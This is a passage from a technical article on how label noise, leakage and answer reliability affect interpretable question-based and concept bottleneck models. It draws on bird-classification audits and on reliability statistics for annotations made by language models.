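in units of the weight that the research question would have with true answers. For e = 0.115, the weights are 0.63 and 0.31. The readout uses the percentage question to make up for some of the errors in the research question, which raises the explained variance from 59% to 67% of what true answers would give. But the weights now suggest that percentages matter in their own right, which is false.

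This also happens in image models. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the concept labels used for training. For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, they followed the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model, including a grey back and white upperparts. With 20% of the labels flipped, the order of the five mostly stayed the same. With 40% flipped, their weights fell sharply and irrelevant concepts gained large weights. Some of this may be ordinary estimation error, because flips at that rate leave a multiplier of only 0.2 and the readout has to estimate a weight for each of 112 concepts in each of 200 species.

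### Errors that depend on the target

Everything so far assumes that errors are unrelated to the target among inputs with the same true answer. Without that assumption, the covariance has another term:

cov(Z, Y) = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × cov(T, Y) + the average covariance of Z and Y among inputs with the same T

The extra term can be positive or negative, so wrong answers can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, if a yes/no target and the true answer to a question are unrelated and each is evenly split between yes and no, they differ for half of the inputs. If the answerer gives the target's value instead of the true answer in a fifth of those cases, it is still 90% accurate, but the recorded answer correlates with the target at 0.2, although the true correlation is zero.

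A vision model could recognise a bird's species and answer questions using general facts about that species. Park and colleagues created a similar situation by asking ChatGPT to fill in each species' attributes without showing it individual photographs. Its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Coin flips would match about half of all yes/no labels, so this figure probably measures the overlap between the attributes marked as present.

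A concept bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels identified 68.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels. When Park and colleagues flipped 10% of the human labels at random, accuracy fell to 57.7%. This is probably because ChatGPT makes the same mistakes for every bird of a species, so a wrong list of attributes can still identify the species. A reader of the explanations would be worse off with ChatGPT's labels than with the randomly flipped ones, even though the model's accuracy is higher.

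### Redundant questions as an error-correcting code

Overlapping questions can protect a prediction from wrong answers, just as extra symbols protect a message from transmission errors. If three differently worded questions have the same true answer and independent error rates of 11.5%, the majority answer is wrong only 3.7% of the time. For a balanced question, using the majority answer raises the share of the correlation that remains from 0.77 to 0.93.

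Asking all three questions doesn't help if the answerer makes the same mistakes on each. *Complementary Attributes* (Xu, Tsang and Liu, 2018) adds the opposite of each attribute to the list, such as "not small" alongside "small". The true answer to one determines the true answer to the other, so asking both can correct errors only if the answerer sometimes gets one right and the other wrong.

The comparison with error-correcting codes is most exact when the task is to identify a class from answers. Suppose the descriptions of any two classes differ in at least τ answers, and the readout picks the class whose description is closest to the recorded answers. *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data* (2019) uses the standard result that the choice is still correct if fewer than τ/2 answers are wrong. With τ = 7, for example, the readout still picks the right class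 when any three answers are wrong.

This guarantee depends on the two most similar classes, so it is often too pessimistic for the rest. In *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009) developed a probabilistic version for zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes that have no training examples. A builder first works out how many wrong answers the system can tolerate, then how much training data the answerers need to stay within that limit.

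For yes/no questions, let G(k) be the probability that the description of at least one wrong class differs from the recorded answers in k places or fewer. If the builder accepts a probability γ of choosing the wrong class, the tolerable number of errors is G⁻¹(γ), the largest k for which G(k) is at most γ. With M questions, this gives a tolerable error rate of

G⁻¹(γ) / M

per question. The number of errors varies from input to input, so in practice the average rate should be somewhat below this.

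If 100 classes are described by random lists of independent, balanced answers and γ is 5%, the system can tolerate two errors in 20 questions (10%) and nine in 40 (22.5%). Seven questions would be enough to give all 100 classes different descriptions, so most of the others protect against errors. Real questions overlap and real classes resemble one another, which lowers the tolerance. *Zero-Shot Image Classification Using Coupled Dictionary Embedding* (2019) uses the same framework and notes that two classes with similar attributes leave less room for error than two with very different ones.

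Error correction also can't supply information that the descriptions lack. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower limit on the worst-case error that remains even with perfect attribute detectors. Before collecting any answers, a builder can compute this limit from the table that relates attributes to classes and use it to check whether the descriptions can distinguish the classes.

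### How accurate the answers are in practice

Benara and colleagues tested QA-Emb's answerers on 54 labelled datasets, which provide the best evidence about answer accuracy in text systems. The questions include whether a text contains irony, is spam, is ungrammatical or describes a need for evacuation.

The fairly high average accuracy can hide questions that have become useless. On the question about mathematics research, the models had high sensitivity but very low specificity, so the multiplier is close to zero and the answer has almost no predictive value. Benara and colleagues expect the questions they used for fMRI to be easier, which is plausible because many of them are simple.

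The 88.5% for QA-Emb's distilled network and the 96% for Sun and colleagues' CQG-MBQA classifier heads measure agreement with an LLM, so they put only loose limits on accuracy. For yes/no answers, if the LLM is wrong in a share t of cases and the network imitating it disagrees with it in a share d, the network's error rate can be anywhere from |t − d| to t + d. Suppose both LLMs are 90% accurate. The error rate could then be between 1.5% and 21.5% for QA-Emb's network and between 6% and 14% for CQG-MBQA's heads. A network could be more accurate than the LLM it imitates if most of its disagreements correct the LLM's mistakes.

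Even if the 11.5% disagreement were all new errors, the single-question formula would greatly overstate their effect on a prediction that uses many answers. The formula predicts that a balanced question loses 23% of its correlation, but QA-Emb's average score fell by less than 3% after distillation. For one of the three listeners, the score rose from 0.081 to 0.083.

Benara and colleagues also ran the same 674 questions with different answerers. The mean correlation was 0.105 with Mistral-7B and 0.112 with LLaMA-3 8B. Adding worked examples to LLaMA's prompt raised it to 0.114, and averaging the answers from all three gave 0.116. The 0.011 difference between the lowest and highest scores is slightly larger than the gap by which QA-Emb trails the best opaque embedding. These differences are small and not consistent across listeners, but they suggest that wrong answers caused a substantial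 part of that gap, at least with the weaker answerers.

### Adding known errors to concept labels

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a probability between 0 and 40%. They used CUB and AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 animal species with 85 yes/no attributes. Every model had a linear readout.

Without added noise, the independent model on CUB got 96.5% of the concepts and 74.3% of the species right. The table shows how accuracy changed as the noise increased. The independent and sequential models have the same concept accuracy because they share a concept predictor.

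| Labels flipped | Concepts correct: independent and sequential | Species correct: independent | Species correct: sequential | Concepts correct: joint | Species correct: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 59.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

A network that sees many examples can learn the more common label despite random flips, so its final answers can have a lower error rate than the flip rate. This is why the separately trained predictor gave only 14.6% wrong answers with 40% label noise.

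That 14.6% is misleadingly low, however. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on these and 98.6% on the others. This is probably because the susceptible concepts are mostly those that a species actually has, and the predictor had begun to answer "no" to nearly everything, which would be the rare-"yes" problem again. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

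The noise also made the readout worse, especially in the independent model, where the readout is trained on the flipped labels. Refitting it on the concept predictor's answers, as in the sequential model, raised accuracy by 9 points at 10% noise and by 24 points at 30%, although it had made almost no difference in Koh and colleagues' experiment without added noise. With 20% noise, a more flexible two-layer readout scored 47.4%, compared with 50.3% for the linear one.

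Park and colleagues then replaced every predicted concept in the test photographs with its reference label. Accuracy was 99.8% for the independent model trained on clean labels, 95.7% for the one trained with 20% noise and 53.1% for the one trained with 40%. The readout trained with 20% noise therefore still worked well with correct answers, but badly with the predictor's mistakes. Training with 40% noise damaged the readout so much that even correct answers could not bring it back to the clean model's accuracy. The reference labels describe the species, so the 99.8% does not estimate O for questions about individual photographs.

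The joint model kept the best task accuracy, but at 40% noise it got only 57.3% of the concepts right. Its concept entries presumably still helped identify the species but no longer meant what their names suggest. Its task score is therefore a poor measure of how much the noise damaged the answers.

AwA2 was more resistant than CUB to low levels of noise. The independent model's accuracy fell from 86.5% with clean labels to 82.3% at 20% noise and 77.1% at 30%, before dropping to 41.9% at 40%. With clean labels, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 96.5% on CUB, yet it identified the right species more often. The system can probably tolerate more wrong answers on AwA2 because it has to distinguish 50 quite different animals instead of 200 birds, many of them closely related. So a builder can't use answer accuracy to compare answering loss between tasks.

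Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across labels. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the confidence ratings of CUB's annotators to create a more realistic pattern. They flipped 10% of the highest-rated labels, 20% of the next highest, and so on. A joint model's task accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3%, which is within the variation between training runs. Its concept AUC fell more clearly, from 0.937 to 0.876. Concept AUC is the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case.

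Penaloza and colleagues also point out that ordinary training can create wrong labels. Developers often crop images at random to make a model more robust, and a crop may remove a bird's tail while the label still describes it. Their alternative loss function treats a label as better than the model's own guess but not necessarily correct. Task accuracy with this loss function was 80.0% on the original labels and 79.3% with the confidence-based noise.

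Both studies add errors to the training labels, so their results reflect how noise affects learning as well as prediction. A builder can measure how much wrong answers alone reduce predictive power by taking oracle answers, flipping them at each question's measured error rates, refitting the readout, and scoring it on test inputs with the same kind of flips. Repeating this at several error rates gives a curve of score against error rate for that task and question list.

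The score from the real answers may not fall on the curve, because simulated flips are independent of one another and of the target. A higher score suggests the real answers contain extra information about the target. A lower score suggests the answerer makes related mistakes on several questions, or makes most of its mistakes on the inputs where the answer matters most.

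## Getting oracle answers and testing whether they are an upper bound

Coverage loss and answering loss both depend on O, the score with oracle answers, which is usually the hardest of the four scores to obtain. No one has a list of true answers to "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" for thousands of podcast snippets, so a builder has to collect answers from some source and treat them as true. If the source makes mistakes or uses information that is not in the input, O is wrong, and so is the division of the loss between missing questions and bad answers.

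### Where oracle answers can come from

Experts are the obvious source of oracle answers, but they are expensive, so most inputs get only one reading. For the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two radiologists graded arthritis and joint space narrowing, and a third settled some of their disagreements. A single radiologist recorded every other concept, such as bone spurs.

One careful person can still be less accurate than the answerer. Suppose the true answer to a balanced question has a correlation of 0.5 with the target. If an expert is wrong 10% of the time at random, the correlation between the expert's answers and the target is 0.40. A language model that is wrong 5% of the time at random reaches 0.45, so the measured answering loss is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, while the real loss is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. Taking the majority answer of three such experts with independent errors would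 raise the oracle's correlation to 0.47.

Combining annotators' answers doesn't remove mistakes they share, and it only works if they all judged the same input. Koh and colleagues' majority vote on the bird attributes doesn't meet this condition, because the voters looked at different photographs of a species.

Structured records, such as hospital databases, contain answers already recorded for another purpose. The project behind the knee x-rays recorded most features only for people who had reached grade 2 arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros for everyone else. For those people, the "answer" about bone spurs comes from the arthritis grade, which the model has to predict. The records also contained fractional values for joint space narrowing that describe change between visits. A single x-ray cannot show that change, so Koh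 and colleagues dropped the fractions.

A stronger model is cheap and fast, but it may make the same error on a question as the answerer. If both count vaccination as a "treatment", the misreading loss appears to be zero. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the program that creates each input also sets the true answers, but the inputs may be much simpler than real ones.

Existing datasets rarely solve the problem. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. All ten had at least one flaw, such as noisy, missing or subjective annotations or no clear practical use. CUB, the bird dataset, had all of these flaws and appeared in 72 of the papers.

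### When the oracle score is an upper bound

Let T be the true answers, Z the answerer's replies and Y the target. Suppose the replies depend on the input only through T, apart from errors unrelated to the target. Then Z has nothing to add about Y once T is known, and a standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(T; Y)

With enough data and a flexible enough readout, no answerer could beat the oracle.

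The bound also holds for linear regression if each reply depends only on the true answer to its own question. A yes/no answer has just two values, so the average reply is a linear function of the true answer. For any set of weights on the replies, some linear readout of the true answers therefore makes the same predictions on average without the random variation, so its squared error can't be larger.

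In practice, A₁ can still exceed O because of leakage, errors in the oracle answers or, with few test inputs, chance.

A builder can also find a violation when O is higher than A₁, by fitting one readout on the oracle answers alone and another on the oracle answers and the replies together. If O is 0.84, A₁ is 0.76 and the combined readout scores 0.87, the replies contain useful information that the oracle answers lack, and O is not a safe upper bound.

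This test doesn't identify the cause, because a second noisy reading of the same question also helps when the oracle is noisy. Independent answers from another expert can help distinguish oracle errors from leakage. If adding them to the first expert's answers also raises the score to about 0.87, oracle errors are enough to explain the result. If the score doesn't rise, leakage is more likely.

### Refitting the readout or only replacing the answers

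O requires a readout fitted on oracle answers. Feeding oracle answers to the readout fitted on the answerer's replies is easier, but it gives a different and usually lower score.

In the earlier example, the target depends only on whether a text describes research. With an 11.5% error rate on that question, the readout gives it a weight of 0.63 and gives the irrelevant question about percentages a weight of 0.31. This readout explains 67% of the variance that true answers could explain. Feeding it true answers raises this to 90%, and refitting it on them raises it to 100%, because the weight on percentages falls to zero. A builder who replaced the answers without refitting would wrongly attribute the remaining 10% to missing questions.

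Koh and colleagues introduced this kind of replacement for concept bottleneck models and called it *test-time intervention*. It was meant to let a radiologist correct the model after noticing that it had mistaken something else for a bone spur. They simulated the radiologist by replacing predicted concept values with recorded ones. On the knee x-rays, they began with the concept whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, compared with 0.441 for the standard network.

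The x-ray questions therefore cover at least as much as that network could extract from the image. The oracle result is partial, since eight answers still came from the model. It may also be too favourable, because some recorded values were zeros that followed from the grade.

How much the corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model, whose readout was trained on recorded concepts, had the lowest error of the three types when all ten values were corrected, but slightly higher error than the others when none were. The sequential and joint readouts were trained on predicted concepts, which have a different distribution from the recorded ones. In one joint model trained with little weight on concept accuracy, correct values slightly increased the error. Correct answers can therefore lower the score when the readout has learned to use the entries as something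 other than answers.

The format of the answers can also cause problems. In the sequential and joint bird models, the readout takes unbounded scores instead of zeros and ones, so a correct "yes" has no natural value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each score for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed probabilities to the readout benefited more from corrections, but its error without them was higher (0.224 compared with 0.199).

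*Measuring What Matters* shows how large the difference between readouts can be. It compares two bottleneck models on skin images. One learned seven concepts from clinicians' annotations, and the other used scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a description fits an image. With their own predicted answers, the models detected melanoma with almost the same accuracy, 69.0% and 69.7%. When the clinicians' answers replaced the predictions, the first model's accuracy rose to 83.8%, while the CLIP-based model's fell to 68.8%. A test of only the CLIP-based model would have suggested that better answers don't improve accuracy.

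Text studies can make the proper comparison by fitting one readout on reference features and another on extracted features. McInerney and colleagues (2023) did this with health records in *CHiLL*, training linear classifiers on a language model's noisy answers to experts' questions. On standard prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, these classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on reference features.

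A₁ was close to O, so the answering loss was small. That is encouraging, but similar scores don't prove that the answers were right, because errors in the reference features would lower O and leakage would raise A₁. Readmission is also hard to predict, so moderate differences between the two sets of features may not show up in the scores. McInerney and colleagues did find that the learned weights agreed well with clinical expectations, which makes heavy leakage less likely.

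If an oracle covers only some of the questions, the builder can correct those answers and refit the model. Kazhdan and colleagues did this on CUB by ranking the attributes by importance and replacing the predicted values of the top few with reference labels, in both the training and the test photographs. They then fitted a new logistic regression and repeated the process with more attributes. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy each additional set of correct answers recovers. Accuracy passed 96% with only 32 of the 112 attributes, a result that reflects the reference labels more than the birds themselves.

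### The audit of the CUB bird benchmark

With all 112 reference labels, Kazhdan and colleagues' readout identified 96.4% of the birds. A concept bottleneck model got 75.7% right using its predicted attributes, and a standard network got 82.7%. The reference labels were the species-level ones from Koh and colleagues. With the original annotations of each photograph, the best classifier in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues reached only 37.5%. These two oracles lead to opposite conclusions about the same 7-point gap:

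| Oracle answers | O | Coverage loss | Answering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species-level labels | 96.4% | −13.7 points | 20.7 points |
| Annotations of each photograph | 37.5% | 45.2 points | −38.2 points |

Neither row is a sound measurement. The species-level labels work as a code that identifies the species, for which eight yes/no answers would be enough in principle, and the annotations of single photographs are noisy. So the builder can't conclude from the first row that only the answers need improving, or from the second that the questions miss most of what the network uses.

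The two sets of labels disagree on about 18% of image–concept pairs, and Saralajew and colleagues traced the disagreement to several causes. Sometimes the species has an attribute that the photograph doesn't show, for example because the legs are hidden. Majority voting also erases differences between males and females or between plumages. Some annotators described a bird's tail when only its head was visible. In about 64% of the disagreements, the annotator marked an attribute as present that was absent in the species-level labels, so hidden body parts are not the main cause.

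An answerer that reproduced the annotations exactly would agree with the species-level labels on about 82% of pairs. The ordinary bottleneck model in the audit agreed with those labels on 94.8%. Annotator error accounts for some of the disagreement between the annotations and the labels, so 82% is not a precise limit for a model that answers only from what is visible. But 95% agreement is hard to explain unless the model often recognises the species and fills in its typical attributes.

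Saralajew and colleagues then tested in the audit whether the models' predictions depended on the attribute scores shown to users. They fitted a new linear readout on those scores and subtracted its accuracy from the model's own. They call the difference the *bypass gap*. A large gap means the model uses information that its visible scores don't contain.

| Training labels | Model | Own accuracy | Readout on visible scores | Bypass gap |
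|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species-level | Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 points |
| Species-level | Concept bottleneck model | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 points |
| Annotations of each photograph | Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 points |
| Annotations of each photograph | Concept bottleneck model | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 point |

The bypass is only part of the explanation, because readouts on the visible scores still beat the 37.5% oracle by 15 to 32 points. The scores themselves must therefore carry information about the species that the annotations lack. Some of this information could be legitimate, since a score can reflect *how* yellow a wing is, while the annotation records only whether it is yellow.

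To find where the rest comes from, Saralajew and colleagues trained a series of models only to predict the attributes, using species-level labels. They varied how much of the photograph each attribute score could use, then fitted a linear readout to predict the species from the fixed scores.

| What each score can draw on | Attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
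| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information comes from parts of the image beyond the patch that shows the attribute. But the smaller patches also made the attribute predictions worse, and changing the network may have had other effects, so the whole 29-point drop can't be attributed to leakage. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as attributes raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered attribute accuracy to 70.6%.

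The 43% is close to the oracle's 37.5%, but it comes from a model trained on the other set of labels. The same 33-pixel model reached 25.2% when trained on the annotations of each photograph. In this case the annotations do behave like an upper bound, and the answering loss is about 12 points.

Models restricted to small patches still often relied on the wrong one. With species-level labels, the strongest response was close to the correct body part in 80% of cases for head attributes, but in only 18% for body attributes. The model often used the distinctive head to answer questions about the wings or tail. With annotations of each photograph, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

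Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part that each attribute refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the attribute's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species 19.4% of the time. Since the score hardly changes when the body part is blurred, it is not really an answer to a question about that part.

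### Conditions for a valid oracle

These problems suggest that oracle answers should describe each individual input, come from someone who doesn't know the target, follow the intended reading of the question, and have a known reliability.

The oracle should judge exactly what the answerer receives. QA-Emb answers its questions from ten words at a time, so an expert who hears the whole story would know things that no answerer could find in the snippet. The text version of the robot benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* makes a similar distinction between a robot and its caption. Some captions omit whether the robot has antennae. The robot's true value is still recorded, but the right answer about the caption is that the information is missing.

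Hiding the target from annotators is easy when the target is a brain recording and harder when they can guess it. A bird expert will recognise a crow and may mark its wings black without checking. Showing separate crops of the wing or beak would make this less likely. For a clinical record, the builder should check whether anyone filled in fields based on the diagnosis.

Each question also needs an explicit definition. Some CUB annotators called a belly red and others called the same colour rufous, a reddish brown. Defining whether rufous counts as red makes the oracle consistent. The answerer may still misread the question, but we can then detect this by comparing its answers with the oracle's.

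Annotators' confidence is not enough to show that their answers are reliable. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the annotations that CUB's workers had marked as definite, agreement with the species-level labels rose only from 82% to 84%, and they lost 45% of the pairs. Species accuracy fell because the readout lost more from the missing answers than it gained from greater certainty. A more useful check is to have a second person answer a sample of the same questions without seeing the first person's answers. The number of answers needed depends on the size of the loss the builder wants to detect.

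### What known concept values allow

Synthetic data let researchers remove a question and check whether the calculation detects the loss. The robot benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* contains 7,680 robots made from nine body parts, and a known rule determines how likely each robot is to belong to one of two types. One bottleneck model used the seven concepts in the rule. Another replaced the general question of whether the feet are pointy or flat with the six specific foot types in the training data. The test data contained ten foot types.

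| Question list | Standard network | All answers corrected | Predicted answers | Coverage loss | Answering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 92.0% | 84.5% | −4 points | 7.5 points |
| Incomplete | 88% | 85.7% | 77.6% | 2 points | 8.1 points |

Changing the questions shifted the coverage loss by about six points and the answering loss by less than one, as should happen if they measure different things. The extra coverage loss also occurred mostly where expected, on robots with unfamiliar feet. With every answer corrected, accuracy on these robots was 77% with the incomplete list and 91% with the complete one. On the other robots, it was 92% and 93%. Robots with unfamiliar feet made up 40% of the test robots, so they account for nearly all of the difference.

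The answering losses in the table are probably too large, because the readout was fitted on true concepts and not refitted on the predicted ones. The detector was no better than chance at identifying whether a robot has knees, but the readout still gave weight to its answer. Setting that weight to zero raised accuracy with predicted answers. It also reduced the gain from correcting every concept, from about eight points to one or two, because the readout could no longer use correct answers about knees. A builder who compared only accuracies before correction would choose the restricted readout and not find out how much accuracy could improve with better answers.

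The same benchmark tests a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as a substitute for an expert. The model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the questions correctly. The expert's answers recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect answers gave, but the model's recovered only 11%. The expert was equally accurate on every concept, while the model was right only half the time about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping just their answers about knees almost exactly swapped their results. Newer models may well recognise the knees, but average accuracy would still be a poor way to choose an oracle.

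A useful control is to give a model its own answers as corrections. The researchers rounded each predicted probability to yes or no and fed it back as they would a true answer. For the standard bottleneck model with the complete list, this changed nothing, while true answers raised accuracy by 25.4 points on the robots that received corrections. For a model with concepts written by a language model and scored by CLIP, its own rounded answers and the true answers each lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The loss therefore came from replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers, and does not show that the true answers were less informative. Builders can run this control on real data without any oracle answers.

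The task in a second benchmark is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The benchmark's 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid exactly when all 27 answers are "yes". The true answers therefore determine the label. Even with correct answers, the standard bottleneck model's logistic readout gave boards with two violations an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. This error comes entirely from the readout, but on real data it could easily be mistaken for coverage loss.

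Known answers also show how errors cluster. On clear images, the detector got 2.5% of the constraints wrong. If these errors were independent, about half of the boards would contain at least one, but only 25% did. Mistakes tend to fall on the same boards because a single misread digit can make the answers for its row, column and block all wrong.

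## Asking each question several times: reliability estimates and averaged answers

A builder can estimate A∞, the score that remains once random errors have averaged out, without any true answers. It only takes repeated replies to the same questions:

1. Decide what will change between repetitions. It could be the random sampling of the reply, the wording, the order of the answer options, the number of questions per prompt or the model.
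2. Collect k replies to every question, on a sample of inputs that resembles the full data.
3. Calculate each question's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its answers that recurs when those conditions change.
4. Average the k replies, refit the readout on the averages, and score it on test inputs with the same number of replies.
5. Do this for one reply, two replies and so on up to k, and plot the score against the number of replies.

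The curve rises from A₁ and levels off towards A∞, and the difference between them is the random-error loss. The first step matters most because averaging removes only the errors that vary between repetitions.

### What to change between repetitions

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most likely next word, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 answers "yes" every time and looks perfectly reliable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this setting hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had a model mark 20 short answers twice. The two sets of marks were identical, which gave a reliability coefficient of 1.000, but the coefficient would have been the same if every mark had been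 wrong.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times, with an identical prompt, which of two business models was better. The probability of the first one ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that this range persists at temperature zero because of hardware and rounding effects. Every value was above 0.5, so recording only the most likely reply each time would have shown no variation.

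Sampling at a higher temperature shows how much the replies to one prompt vary, but not how much they depend on its wording. To measure that, the builder has to reword the prompt while still asking the same question. Messing requires the task, the inserted text, the answer format and the amount of reasoning to stay fixed. When Camuffo and colleagues replaced "more likely to succeed" with "better written", the model's choices shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points. That replacement changes the question, so treating it as a rewording would make the answerer look less reliable than it is.

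Putting many questions in one prompt takes fewer model calls, but one answer can influence the next. Camuffo and colleagues recommend comparing joint and separate prompts and changing the order of the questions. Each repetition should also run in a separate conversation, since a model that can see its earlier reply may copy it.

| What changes | Errors that become visible | Errors that stay hidden |
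|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Unstable replies to one prompt | Effects of the wording, answer order and model |
| Wording or answer order | Sensitivity to how the question is put | Mistakes the model makes under every version |
| Model | Mistakes specific to one model | Mistakes that all the models make |

People need time between repetitions so they don't just remember their first answer. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a human expert annotated the same myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, while the language models repeated the task almost immediately. The study treats these as different kinds of reliability, because a person's standards can drift over months.

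For yes/no answers, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five wordings, 20 samples of each and two models, or at least three wordings and ten samples of each from one model. Even the minimum requires 30 replies per question for each input, so with hundreds of questions it is practical only for a small pilot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) combined each of 40 items with 48 prompts, both answer orders and four repeats, for a total of 15,360 replies. This kind of *crossed* design, which tests every input under every condition, can show how much of the variation comes from each condition.

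### Correlation, kappa and variance components

The *test-retest correlation* is the correlation, across inputs, between two answers to the same question. If all errors are random and independent, it equals the square of the correlation between the recorded and the true answers. The balanced question with an 11.5% error rate keeps 0.77 of its correlation with the target, so its test-retest correlation is 0.59. If the same 11.5% of answers were wrong on every repetition, the test-retest correlation would be 1.

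*Cohen's kappa* measures how often two sets of replies agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets were unrelated but kept their yes-rates. For the earlier question, with a true yes-rate of 5% and an error rate of 4%, two independent replies agree on 92% of texts. Chance alone would give 84%, so kappa is only 0.51. When both sets have the same yes-rate, kappa equals the test-retest correlation.

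Some researchers consider kappa too strict when one answer is rare. *DialToM* (2026), for example, uses Gwet's AC1, which is more stable in such cases. But a low kappa is useful when building a question-defined representation, because rare "yes" answers carry most of a question's information and kappa falls when they don't recur.

Both coefficients depend on the inputs as well as the answerer. With an error rate of 11.5%, reliability is 0.59 if half of the true answers are "yes" but 0.22 if only 5% are. A pilot that deliberately includes many "yes" cases would therefore make the answers look more reliable than they will be in use.

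KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, uses a single set of yes/no answers to estimate how well answers to different questions agree. It does not measure whether repeated answers to the same question agree. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. On the 180 responses with usable output, KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the known correct ones, although 4.7% of the model's verdicts were wrong. In simulations with that error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the responses differed. A good question list covers many unrelated properties, so it may have a low KR-20 even if every answer is correct.

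*Generalizability theory* divides the variation in answers among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which has a single error term for everything. For one question asked about many inputs in several wordings, the model is

answer = overall mean + input effect + wording effect + remainder

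The remainder contains random noise and any effect that a wording has on particular inputs. If the three effects have variances σ²_i, σ²_w and σ²_e, the reliability of an average over k wordings is

relative reliability = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_e/k)

absolute reliability = σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²_w/k + σ²_e/k)

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines relative and absolute reliability coefficients for designs that vary models as well as prompts. Relative reliability is the right measure if every input gets the same wordings, because the readout's constant term absorbs a shift that affects all inputs equally. If the builder fits the readout with one wording and applies it with another, the shift becomes an error, so absolute reliability is the better measure.

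This approach also works for a deterministic model. Zhu simulated one whose replies never varied for a given wording but shifted when the wording changed. Repeating the same prompt would give a reliability of 1, while the absolute reliability across wordings averaged 0.865. Estimates from three wordings were very imprecise, with 90% of the simulated studies giving values between 0.667 and 0.988.

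With only one reply per combination, nobody can tell whether a wording affects the reply to a particular input or the reply was noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three replies per combination for this reason. Estimated variances can also come out negative by chance, and researchers set them to zero. *CyclicJudge* (2026) did this for the variation between repeated generations from Gemini and Claude, and warns that such a zero means the variation is negligible compared with the remaining noise.

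Published variance shares often describe a benchmark average, which can be misleading here because a readout uses the individual answers. Messing analysed 141 safety ratings by three models and found that noise between repeats contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean. This noise was a large component of the variance for individual items, but averaging over 141 items removed most of it, so it could still matter a great deal for a readout.

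### Removing random error from a correlation

The correction for attenuation is due to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Suppose each reply is the sum of a recurring part M, which is the answerer's long-run average for that input, and an error E unrelated to M and to the target. The error doesn't change the covariance with the target, but it adds variance to the answer. If r is the reliability, the correlation without random error is

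r_true = r_observed / √r

Here "true" means the recurring part M, which may still be wrong. Spearman's full formula also corrects for noise in the target, but a builder omits that correction because A∞ and the other scores all use the same noisy target.

Averaging k replies leaves the variance of M unchanged and divides the variance of E by k, if the errors are independent. This gives the *Spearman-Brown formula* for the reliability of the average:

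r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For example, suppose a question has a reliability of 0.6 and its single replies correlate with the target at 0.40. Without random error, the correlation would be 0.40 / √0.6 = 0.52. Averaging five replies raises the reliability to 3 / 3.4 = 0.88 and the expected correlation to 0.52 × √0.88 = 0.485.

| Replies averaged | Reliability | Expected correlation with the target |
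|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.400 |
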